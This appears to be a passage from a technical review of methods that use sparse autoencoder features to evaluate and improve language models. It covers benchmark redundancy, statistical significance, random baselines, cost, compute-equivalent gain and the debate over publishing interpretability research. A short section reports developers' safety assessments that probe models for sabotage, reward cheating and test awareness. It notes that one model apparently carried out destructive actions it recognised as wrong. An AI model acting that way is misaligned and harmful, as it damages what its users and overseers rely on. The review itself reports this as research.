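Developers compare the checkpoints from a training run by testing each one on many benchmarks. This is expensive, and some of the questions may add little information. *Qwen-Scope* gives an example of two word problems that require the same calculation, one about the share of blue spools of thread and the other about the share of red socks.

The direct way to measure redundancy is to rank a group of models on random subsets of a benchmark and see how soon the ranking agrees with the one from the full set. This requires every model's answers. The Qwen team proposes a substitute that requires no answers. It runs the questions through one model and records which SAE features are active at the last token of each. Let $c_n$ be the average share of the benchmark's features that a random subset of $n$ questions activates. For a benchmark with $N$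 questions and $|F|$ features in total, the feature redundancy is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n.$$

If three questions all activate the same two features, every $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is 3 / 2 = 1.5. If each question activates two features of its own, the shares are ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the redundancy is 2 / 6 = 0.33.

The team compared this score with the direct measure on 17 benchmarks, using 26 pretraining checkpoints that differed in training steps and data mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.85. GSM8K was among the more redundant benchmarks despite its moderate size, while SuperGPQA, with 26,529 questions, had relatively low redundancy.

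Testing 26 checkpoints on all 1,319 GSM8K questions takes 34,294 answers, while a subset of 200 questions would take 5,200. But the smaller test is less precise. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points with 200 questions, compared with 1.1 with the full set. The subset could still separate an early checkpoint from a late one, but it would miss most of the gains of one to three points typical of methods based on SAE features. The Qwen team notes that redundancy can be desirable because it reduces this kind of noise.

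Part of the correlation may come from benchmark size. Even a small fraction of a large benchmark ranks models reliably, which raises the direct measure. Feature redundancy also tends to rise with size, because additional questions activate fewer and fewer new features. SuperGPQA's position shows that size isn't the whole explanation, but the team doesn't report how well the number of questions alone predicts the direct measure.

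The same lists of features can show how far one benchmark covers another. Write $A$ and $B$ for the sets of features that two benchmarks activate. The share of the first benchmark's features that the second also activates is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Both percentages refer to the same shared features, so MATH must activate about six times as many features as GSM8K. A benchmark that activates so many features will share some with almost any other benchmark, even one that tests different skills.

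The team also asked whether benchmarks with overlapping features give similar results. Over 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with the similarity of the checkpoints' scores at r = 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability measured by MMLU. These pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they are far from independent. The team didn't test whether ordinary text embeddings would predict the similarity of scores equally well.

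*Qwen-Scope* suggests that developers who already use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. The overlap figures don't establish this, because MATH doesn't cover 37% of GSM8K's features, and two problems can activate the same features and still differ greatly in difficulty. With ORZ-7B, the hybrid model described above closed 88% of the gap on GSM8K but only half of it on MATH, so a developer who tested only on MATH would not have seen how well the method works on easier problems.

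## Whether the features cause the gains

A method that uses SAE features can raise a score even if the features contribute nothing. The score may have risen by chance, a random dictionary might have worked as well, or a simpler way of reading the hidden states might have worked better. Recent studies help distinguish these possibilities, but most test SAEs in general rather than the methods reported to improve models.

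### How far chance can move a score

If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 8.6 points, or between two and three problems, for a model that scores 33% on AIME's 30 problems, but only 1.6 points for a model that scores 85% on MATH500.

An average over $m$ benchmarks that count equally has the standard error

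$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{SE}_i^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues used six benchmarks for SAE-Tuning. A model might score 33% on AIME 2024 (with a standard error of 8.6 points), 25% on AIME 2025 (7.9), 75% on AMC23 (6.8), 85% on MATH500 (1.6), 35% on GPQA (3.4) and 30% on Minerva (2.8). Its average score would then have a standard error of 2.4 points. About 90% of the variance in that average comes from AIME and AMC23, which contain only 100 of the 1,070 problems.

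A comparison involves two uncertain scores. If both averages have a standard error of 2.4 points, their difference has a standard error of 3.4 points, and researchers usually want a difference to be at least twice its standard error. The table applies this standard to some results from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Test size | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
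| Xie: SAE feature and no steering, Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K | 1,319 | 29.8 | 1.8 | 17 |
| Venhoff: 32B hybrid and base model on MATH500 (ORZ) | 500 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Deng: SASFT and token penalty, Gemma-2-9B switching to Chinese | about 30,000 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 7.2 |
| Wang: best SAE-tuned checkpoint and R1-Distill | 1,070 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Galichin: feature 61104 and no steering on AIME | 30 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
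| Jing: rise on AIME with SAERL | 30 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| *Less is Enough*: Llama before and after on GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Xie: SAE feature and one added word, Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The two largest ratios come from comparisons with an unmodified base model. Steering with Xie's feature is clearly better than no steering, but not measurably different from putting a single word in the prompt. SASFT is the only method in the table that clearly beats a simpler one, and it corrects a defect instead of adding ability. The SAE-Tuning result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, even without correcting for the team's choice of the best of four checkpoints.

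These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. Training again with a different random seed produces a different model, and testing the first model more carefully doesn't measure how much the two differ.

### Pairing the problems and repeating the runs

The table treats the two scores as independent, which is too cautious when both models answer the same problems. A hard problem lowers both scores, so only the problems on which the models disagree say anything about which is better. If one model alone solves $b$ problems and the other alone solves $c$, the standard error of the difference is

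$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two models each score about 75% on GSM8K and disagree on 166 of the 1,319 problems, with one model right on 96 of those and the other right on 70. The difference in accuracy is 2.0 points. Its standard error is 1.7 points if the scores are treated as independent and 1.0 if they are paired by problem, which moves the result from inconclusive to borderline. Teams could report the paired standard error without running more evaluations, since they already have both models' answers.

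Comparing results problem by problem still gives weak evidence when the test is very small. The four-problem gain on AIME from feature 61104 would be most convincing if it came from four new solutions and no losses. Even then, if the feature had no effect, all four results would change in the same direction one time in eight. Galichin and colleagues also tested ten features, which raises the chance that at least one would show such a gain by luck.

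Most reasoning models sample their answers at random, so the same model gets a different score on each run. Averaging repeated runs reduces this part of the noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill, the model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is why the team recommends at least ten for small benchmarks. The standard deviations of up to 15 points that the paper also mentions are probably ranges between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 problems give a standard deviation of at most about nine points.

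A team can still learn little about performance on other problems from ten runs on the same 30. It needs a second test for that, such as the next year's AIME.

### Re-evaluating the model behind SAE-Tuning

Hochlehnert and colleagues used this procedure to retest models that other teams had made from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Distill's 28.7%. Only DeepScaleR had robust gains across the benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where R1-Distill scored 22.3%.

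Evaluation settings affected scores about as much as training did. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved one AIME score by eight points.

The retest also bears on the baseline for SAE-Tuning. Wang and colleagues reported a single score of 41.18% for R1-Distill, but in the retest it averaged 47.6% on the five benchmarks that the two papers share. Even if it scored only at chance level on GPQA, the sixth benchmark, its six-benchmark average would be 43.8%. If it scored 35% on GPQA, the average would be 45.5%, the same as the average of the 104 SAE-tuned checkpoints in Wang and colleagues' largest experiment.

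The choice of evaluation settings could account for most of the reported gain, though SAE-Tuning may still have some effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings for each model, and the SAE-tuned models might also have scored higher if their settings had been tuned this way.

### Random dictionaries

Once a gain is larger than the noise, the next control is a dictionary that hasn't learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built partly random SAEs and gave them the same tests as ordinary ones. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the steering experiments with feature 61104. They trained three variants on the same 500 million tokens as the ordinary SAE:

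- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The scores that activate each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations. Single-feature probing measures how accurately the best single feature detects a concept, such as a profession, and guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

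| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model could also describe the soft-frozen features almost as well as the trained ones (0.88 against 0.90), so a readable label is weak evidence that SAE training found something real in the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* likewise found that SAEs often got similar interpretability scores whether the language model they were trained on had random or trained weights.

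*Sanity Checks* claims in its abstract that the random baselines match trained SAEs. This is too strong, because it compares trained SAEs with the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all the tests. In the appendix, trained SAEs are significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction that training favours. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a decoder direction far more closely than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

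Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the SAEs should find. They trained four kinds of SAE on vectors generated from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, a top-k design that *Qwen-Scope* also uses, recovered 43%. Feature-gap synthesis targets rare features, which these SAEs tended to miss.

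The appropriate random control depends on how the features are used. For steering, it is a random direction of the same length. Such directions made the base model worse in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments. For choosing training data by coverage, the control is a random dictionary, which might do surprisingly well because similar texts would still activate similar sets of random features.

### A task where the learned features matter

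Learned features clearly beat random ones in at least one application. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as one theorem written for two proof assistants. Their method, SAE-IDF, averages the feature activations for each item and multiplies each feature by a rarity weight:

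$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $\mathrm{df}(f)$ is the number that activate feature $f$. Out of 1,000 items, a feature active on nine gets a weight of log 100 ≈ 4.6, and a feature active on all of them gets zero. The method then picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity.

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks with Gemma-2-9B. Each item counts as 1 if the right match comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on.

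| Representation | Lean 4 to Metamath | Lean 4 to HOL Light | Disease terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Random dictionary with rarity weights | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| SAE features without weights | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| SAE features with rarity weights | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The random dictionary did worse than the plain hidden states on every task, so the gain depends on what the SAE learned. It also depends on the rarity weights, because the unweighted features did worse than the hidden states in 15 of 18 comparisons. Rarity weighting works on features because a feature can be absent from most items, whereas the entries of a hidden state are nearly always nonzero. A similar weighting for hidden states did worse on most tasks.

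Even here, a model trained for retrieval can do better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the mathematical tasks, although Yang and colleagues suspect that the theorems were in its training data. SAE-IDF also leaves the language model unchanged, so its results are evidence that features can carry useful information, but not that they improve a model.

### Classifiers that read hidden states directly

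Many uses of SAE features are detection tasks, such as detecting toxicity or lies. The obvious alternative is a probe, which is trained on labels to find the relevant direction and can use any direction in the space of hidden states. A classifier built on a few SAE features can use only the directions the SAE learned, and it loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) cites it as one of the studies that questioned the quality of SAEs by comparing them with supervised baselines. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. AxBench reported similarly negative results for steering that year.

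Later work on detection mostly agrees, including Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors. But more researchers now use SAEs where they have no labels. SAE-IDF, which needs no matched pairs, beat the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B on all 12 tasks. In *Less is Enough*, even randomly chosen SAE features were better targets for new data than clusters of hidden states. An engineer with a few hundred labelled examples of a fault should probably start with a probe, while an SAE is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

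### Benchmarks that can't rank similar autoencoders

The standard benchmarks are a poor guide for engineers choosing an SAE. Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests, by running each test five times on the same SAE. He used the spread between runs to calculate how much two single runs must differ before the difference is meaningful.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
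|---|---|---|
| Single-feature probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Single-feature probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. At one setting, the noise is almost as large as the score. With 500 features, scores on this test and a related one, spurious correlation removal, fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin advises against using either test.

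He also trained four variants of one SAE design, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably separate the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

This complicates the results on random dictionaries. The gap in single-feature probing between a trained SAE and the best random one was about 0.03, which is below the smallest difference the test can reliably detect between two single runs. Averaging over three seeds makes smaller differences detectable, but the gap still wasn't statistically significant. A small gap could mean that training adds little, or that the test can't detect what it adds. The 113-dataset version of the test, which derives from Kantamneni and colleagues' work, is almost nine times as precise and would be better for this comparison.

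The safest way to judge an SAE used to improve a language model is to measure the model's performance instead of relying on these scores. Two SAEs with the same SAEBench score may yield very different training examples when used to select data.

### Features that change from one training run to the next

A feature that appears in only one SAE is a doubtful basis for a claim about the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It pairs each smaller-data SAE's features with the reference features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A strict match requires both pairings to agree and both cosines to be at least 0.7. The table gives the share of features for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B.

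| Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings (BatchTopK) | Strict match (BatchTopK) | Strict match (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference much sooner, with only a modest gap at 5 million tokens. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case: training looked finished when judged by reconstruction, but the decoder directions from different runs were barely more similar than random directions.

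Even 29% may be an overestimate for the small-data SAEs. In two of three printed examples, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random values. SAEs that started from independent random values might have fewer matches.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, varying the starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred in either nearly all or almost none. Deleting the stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to punctuation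 or fragments of words.

The unstable features from different runs still covered much the same part of the space, but each run divided it up differently. The toy dictionary from the first section shows how this can happen. One SAE might learn the directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the features count as a match, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

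A method can therefore work without reproducible features if it uses many of them together. FineScope compares whole lists of activations, so the same texts can come out as similar under two SAEs that divide the space differently. The match is only approximate, because real SAEs don't allow negative activations. Coverage depends more on which features an SAE learns, because it counts them one at a time.

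Steering with a single feature doesn't require the feature to be reproducible either, as long as the engineer keeps the SAE that contains it. A direction that reliably improves answers on new problems is useful even if no other SAE would find it. Reproducibility matters more for the explanation, because a claim that a model has an "uncertainty feature" is weak if the next SAE training run doesn't produce one.

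### What an autoencoder costs

The compute needed to train an SAE depends mostly on the size of the model, the number of features and the amount of text. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, training one SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would take about 312 GPU hours. The SAE for *Less is Enough* took about 18 GPU hours.

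Training SAEs on less text might save compute, particularly for methods that don't depend on individual features. But Ghosh and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so their results don't show that an SAE trained on 1% of the text needs only 1% of the compute.

Whether the expense pays off depends on how often an engineer reuses the SAE. If it costs $C$ GPU hours to train, each later training run would take $T$, the features save a share $s$ of that, and applying them costs $q$, then the number of runs needed to recover the cost is

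$$N = \frac{C}{sT - q}.$$

For SAERL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the saving in training steps makes $s$ about 0.42, while $C$ is 352 GPU hours and $q$ is 32.6. If an hour counts the same on every type of GPU, a developer whose training runs take 200 GPU hours would need seven runs to see a net saving, and one whose runs take 1,000 hours would need only one. Below about 77 hours per run, selecting the data uses more GPU time than it saves, so using the SAE never gives a net saving, however many runs there are.

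A public SAE reduces $C$ to nearly zero, which makes *Qwen-Scope* valuable to small teams. But it doesn't reduce $q$, and a developer who moves to a newer model may need a new SAE. Swift and Psounis partly avoided this problem by using an SAE for Gemma to choose examples for other models.

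## How the gains compare with standard training, and the dispute over risk

Gains from SAE features are measured in different units, such as training steps, benchmark points and rates of language switching. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common scale for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The CEG is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. The size of the CEG also matters in a dispute over whether interpretability research speeds up AI progress and so makes AI more dangerous.

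### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute $C$, and a new method then raises its score to $p^*$. If reaching $p^*$ without the method would take compute $C'$, then

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Researchers rarely have a model that scores exactly $p^*$, so they estimate $C'$ from models of other sizes. One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is a better way to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of many solutions to a maths problem. Giving the verifier feedback on every step of a solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then

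$$\mathrm{CEG} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed have a CEG above 5. They took their numbers from other teams' papers, though, and teams tend to choose benchmarks on which their methods do well. A high CEG can also mean that extra pretraining barely helps. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions has an estimated CEG of more than 3,900 when human raters judge the answers, but it did not improve results on many standard language benchmarks. *Less is Enough* claims to match Magpie with far fewer examples, but this claim also rests on instruction following, where a small amount of the right training produces large gains.

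The CEG also doesn't show whether a simpler method would work as well. In Xie's experiments, steering Gemma-2-2B with an SAE feature closed 79% of the gap on GSM8K between that model and the unsteered Gemma-2-9B, which would give steering a several-fold CEG. But adding the word "Since" to the prompt closed 76% of the gap, so it would have almost the same CEG without an SAE.

### Converting SAERL's savings

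SAERL is the easiest method to compare with standard training because Jing and colleagues counted the training steps that each method needed to reach a target accuracy. SAERL selects problems by their gradients. It also groups them by their SAE activations and orders each group from easy to hard. The table shows the average number of steps over six benchmarks and how many times more steps the other method needed. For the smaller model, the best method without an SAE was ordering problems by the dataset's difficulty labels, and for the larger model it was a schedule based on the geometry of hidden states.

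| Comparison | Steps, other method | Steps, SAERL | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 537 | 310 | 1.7 |
| Best rival without an SAE, 1.5B | 463 | 310 | 1.5 |
| DAPO, 1.5B | 483 | 417 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 7B | 313 | 223 | 1.4 |
| Best rival without an SAE, 7B | 250 | 223 | 1.1 |

These factors measure the compute that SAERL saves in reaching a score that GRPO also reaches. Davidson and colleagues mention this as an equally valid alternative to their main definition, but the two give different numbers if the benefit varies with scale. The main definition would require running GRPO until it matched SAERL's final score. If GRPO levelled off before then, the factor would be infinite, which would reflect GRPO's limits more than SAERL's benefit.

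The factor also depends on the target, which for each benchmark is the lowest final accuracy among the methods compared, so it changes with the choice of methods. For the same pair of 1.5B training runs, the paper's targets and scoring rules give factors from 1.4 to 1.8. With a batch size of 512 instead of 128, the factor is 1.5 for average accuracy over eight attempts but 1.1 for the share of problems solved at least once in eight.

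The accuracy scores allow a rough conversion into pretraining compute as well. After GRPO, the 7B model scored 10.5 points higher than the 1.5B model. If both had the same amount of pretraining text, the larger one took about 4.7 times the compute. SAERL's gain of 3.1 points at 1.5B is then worth

$$4.7^{3.1/10.5} \approx 1.6$$

times the pretraining compute, and its gain of 1.9 points at 7B about 1.3 times. Compared with the most accurate rival at each size, the factors fall to about 1.3 and 1.1. Two models are very few for estimating a trend, so these numbers are only a check that the step counts are of the right order.

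### Reasoning training and yearly progress

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has itself brought far larger gains than this. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pretraining to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Roughly half of the effect came from the training and half from letting the models reason for longer, so each would account for a factor of about three.

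Developers also improve their algorithms and data every year, which reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. Estimates of the rate vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at 2 to 6 times a year.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates of about 3 to 4 times.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 times by direct comparison of models, with a range from 2 to 400, and calls the method quite unreliable.
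- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what an earlier model could do. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times a year for the rate of progress once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Better data may account for much of it.

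| Improvement | Factor | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| SAERL over the best rival without an SAE | 1.1 to 1.5 | RL training steps |
| SAERL over GRPO | 1.4 to 1.7 | RL training steps |
| Feedback on every step for a verifier | about 8 | Pretraining compute |
| Reasoning training plus longer thinking | about 10 | Pretraining compute |
| One year of progress in algorithms and data | about 10 | All training compute |

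The rows are not like for like. The last row adds up many separate improvements, and the estimate for reasoning models includes extra computation every time the model answers. The most important difference is that SAERL saves compute in only one stage of training. If reinforcement learning takes a share $r$ of the total compute and a method makes that stage $g$ times more efficient, the whole process becomes more efficient by a factor of

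$$G = \frac{1}{1 - r + r/g}.$$

Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models took less than 20% more compute than the models they came from, so $r$ was at most about one sixth. With $g = 1.7$, the overall factor is then 1.08. That equals about 12 days of progress at a rate of 10 times a year, or 24 days at 3 times a year. If a developer spent half its compute on reinforcement learning, the factor would rise to about 1.27, which equals one to three months of progress.

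Such savings are also common in the industry. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more out of its compute. He said multipliers of about 1.2 are frequent, multipliers of about 2 are occasional, and a factor of 10 is rare. If SAERL worked as well on frontier models as it does on small ones, it would be a useful but ordinary improvement.

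### Small models, mathematics and saturated tests

It is uncertain whether SAERL would work as well on frontier models. From the 1.5B model to the 7B model, its advantage over GRPO fell from 1.7 to 1.4, and its advantage over the best rival fell from 1.5 to 1.1. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Jing and colleagues trained the 7B model with a problem ordering they had built using smaller models. An SAE trained on the 7B model itself might have done better. The source of the features does seem to matter, since the 1.5B model's average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.4% when the ordering came from an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B instead of one for Qwen3-1.7B.

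Other improvements have grown with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times for a very small training budget and 26 times for a budget 30 times as large. Experiments on small models can therefore underestimate a method's benefit at larger scale as well as overestimate it.

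The gains also depend on the type of task. Jing and colleagues trained and tested only on tasks with checkable answers, nearly all of them mathematical. Reasoning training helps most on such tasks. It improved results on about 90% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but brought little or no improvement in writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. SAERL relies on the same kind of reward, so there is little reason to expect it to help where reasoning training doesn't.

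Some of the benchmarks leave little room to improve. The 7B model scored 90.4% on GSM8K with plain GRPO and 90.3% with SAERL. Near the top of a benchmark, a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute or to no difference.

A method can also raise average accuracy by making a model more consistent on problems it already solves some of the time, which is a form of elicitation. For the 1.5B model, SAERL raised average accuracy over eight attempts by 2.2 points and the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts by 1.8 points. With the larger batch size, the gains were 1.9 and 0.8 points. SAERL therefore seems to help the model solve some new problems, although given more attempts, the model might have solved them without SAERL.

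### Features in frontier developers' safety assessments

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has published the clearest examples of using SAE features, which it uses to inspect its models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) was the company's first to include mechanistic interpretability methods among its evaluation tools. Anthropic also used SAE features to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, in an assessment that covered sabotage, cheating for rewards and awareness of being tested.

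*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, interpretability methods suggest that the model recognises some of its destructive actions as wrong while carrying them out.

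These examples show features being used for safety, but they don't show whether Anthropic or any other frontier developer uses features to raise benchmark scores. A company that found such a method might keep it secret, since its competitors could copy it.

The Qwen team comes closest to publicly claiming an advantage over standard training. *Qwen-Scope* presents SAEs as development tools, and Alibaba Cloud's announcement claims that feature-guided synthesis makes training data about 15 times more efficient. That figure matches the safety experiment, in which 8,000 examples did nearly as well as 120,000. But each training run also included 50,000 ordinary examples, so the totals were 58,000 and 170,000, and the smaller run used about a third as many examples as the larger one.

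### The worry about publishing

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish work on mechanistic interpretability. They were concerned that people who understand how a network works will have better ideas for improving it, and that publication makes these ideas available to every developer, including those that care little about safety. The research might then advance capabilities faster than it helps anyone control them. Hobbhahn and Chan gave no general answer, but recommended sharing work that could greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest.

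Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument the same year. He supported interpretability research but argued that it could become dangerous if it succeeded, and that researchers who learned enough to advance the frontier significantly should keep their findings private.

SAE features give the first premise some support. SAERL shows that information from inside a model can make training more efficient, and its ordering carries over to a larger model. But saving a few weeks is far from the kind of advance that worried Soares. His argument is about what happens if the field succeeds, so small gains today don't refute it, though they suggest that publishing the SAE methods described so far has done little to speed up frontier AI development.

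Interpretability could also affect capabilities through ideas rather than tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that the discovery of induction heads, which help transformers learn from examples in a prompt, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. Measurements of SAE methods can't show how often this happens, because the benefit appears in someone else's model, sometimes years later.

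The low cost of improving a trained model is a separate reason for concern. Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for an improvement usually costs less than 1% of the original training. Many more people can therefore improve a model than could train one, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover their work. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities with the best available improvements in place, and leaving a safety margin for improvements not yet found. Public SAEs such as Qwen-Scope's further lower the cost of improving a model.

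The risk a method adds depends on what people could already do without it. Kassem and colleagues made base models more harmful by adding a feature for harmful advice, but they had found that feature in models that ordinary fine-tuning had already made harmful. Someone with the weights of an open model could use the same fine-tuning and skip the SAE, so the feature adds little to what a malicious user can already do.

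### The case for practical use

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They argue that some faults persist or get worse as models grow, including hallucinations, bias and the loss of old skills during new training. Ordinary tests can detect these faults but can't show what causes them. Someone who knows the cause can make a targeted repair, which may be cheaper than retraining and less likely to damage other abilities.

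The strongest results with SAE features, the reductions in language switching and endless repetition, fit this argument well. They fix known faults, so they support using features to repair models more than they support the Qwen team's hope that interpretability will drive model development. Goodfire also argues for designing models through their internals, although its reward method uses probes instead of SAE features.

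Orgad and colleagues also criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and ask for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. For example, they ask whether steering with SAE features improves refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA adapter. They accept that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of this kind.

Orgad and colleagues respond only briefly to the worry about capabilities. They note that some researchers regard safety as the only proper goal and see better performance as a dual-use problem, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm. They prefer a broader aim that includes both safety and performance. This addresses what the research is for, but not Hobbhahn and Chan's question of which findings to publish. Orgad and colleagues would count a method that clearly beats ordinary training as a success, but it would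 also be among the first that Hobbhahn and Chan would want to share cautiously.

### The case that the effect is marginal

Sceptics doubt that SAE features offer much beyond simpler methods. If they are right, SAEs are neither very useful for raising capability nor very dangerous. Their main evidence includes AxBench and the negative results that led Google DeepMind to give SAE research lower priority. Orgad and colleagues add evidence about interpretability in general. At a 2025 workshop on making the field more practical, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not practical enough. An earlier study of citations found that most papers that cite interpretability research don't credit it with changing how they train, design or evaluate a model.

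The steering results mostly support the sceptics, but sceptics have a harder time explaining SAERL. Jing and colleagues repeated both halves of SAERL with ordinary hidden states and trained the 1.5B model on the results.

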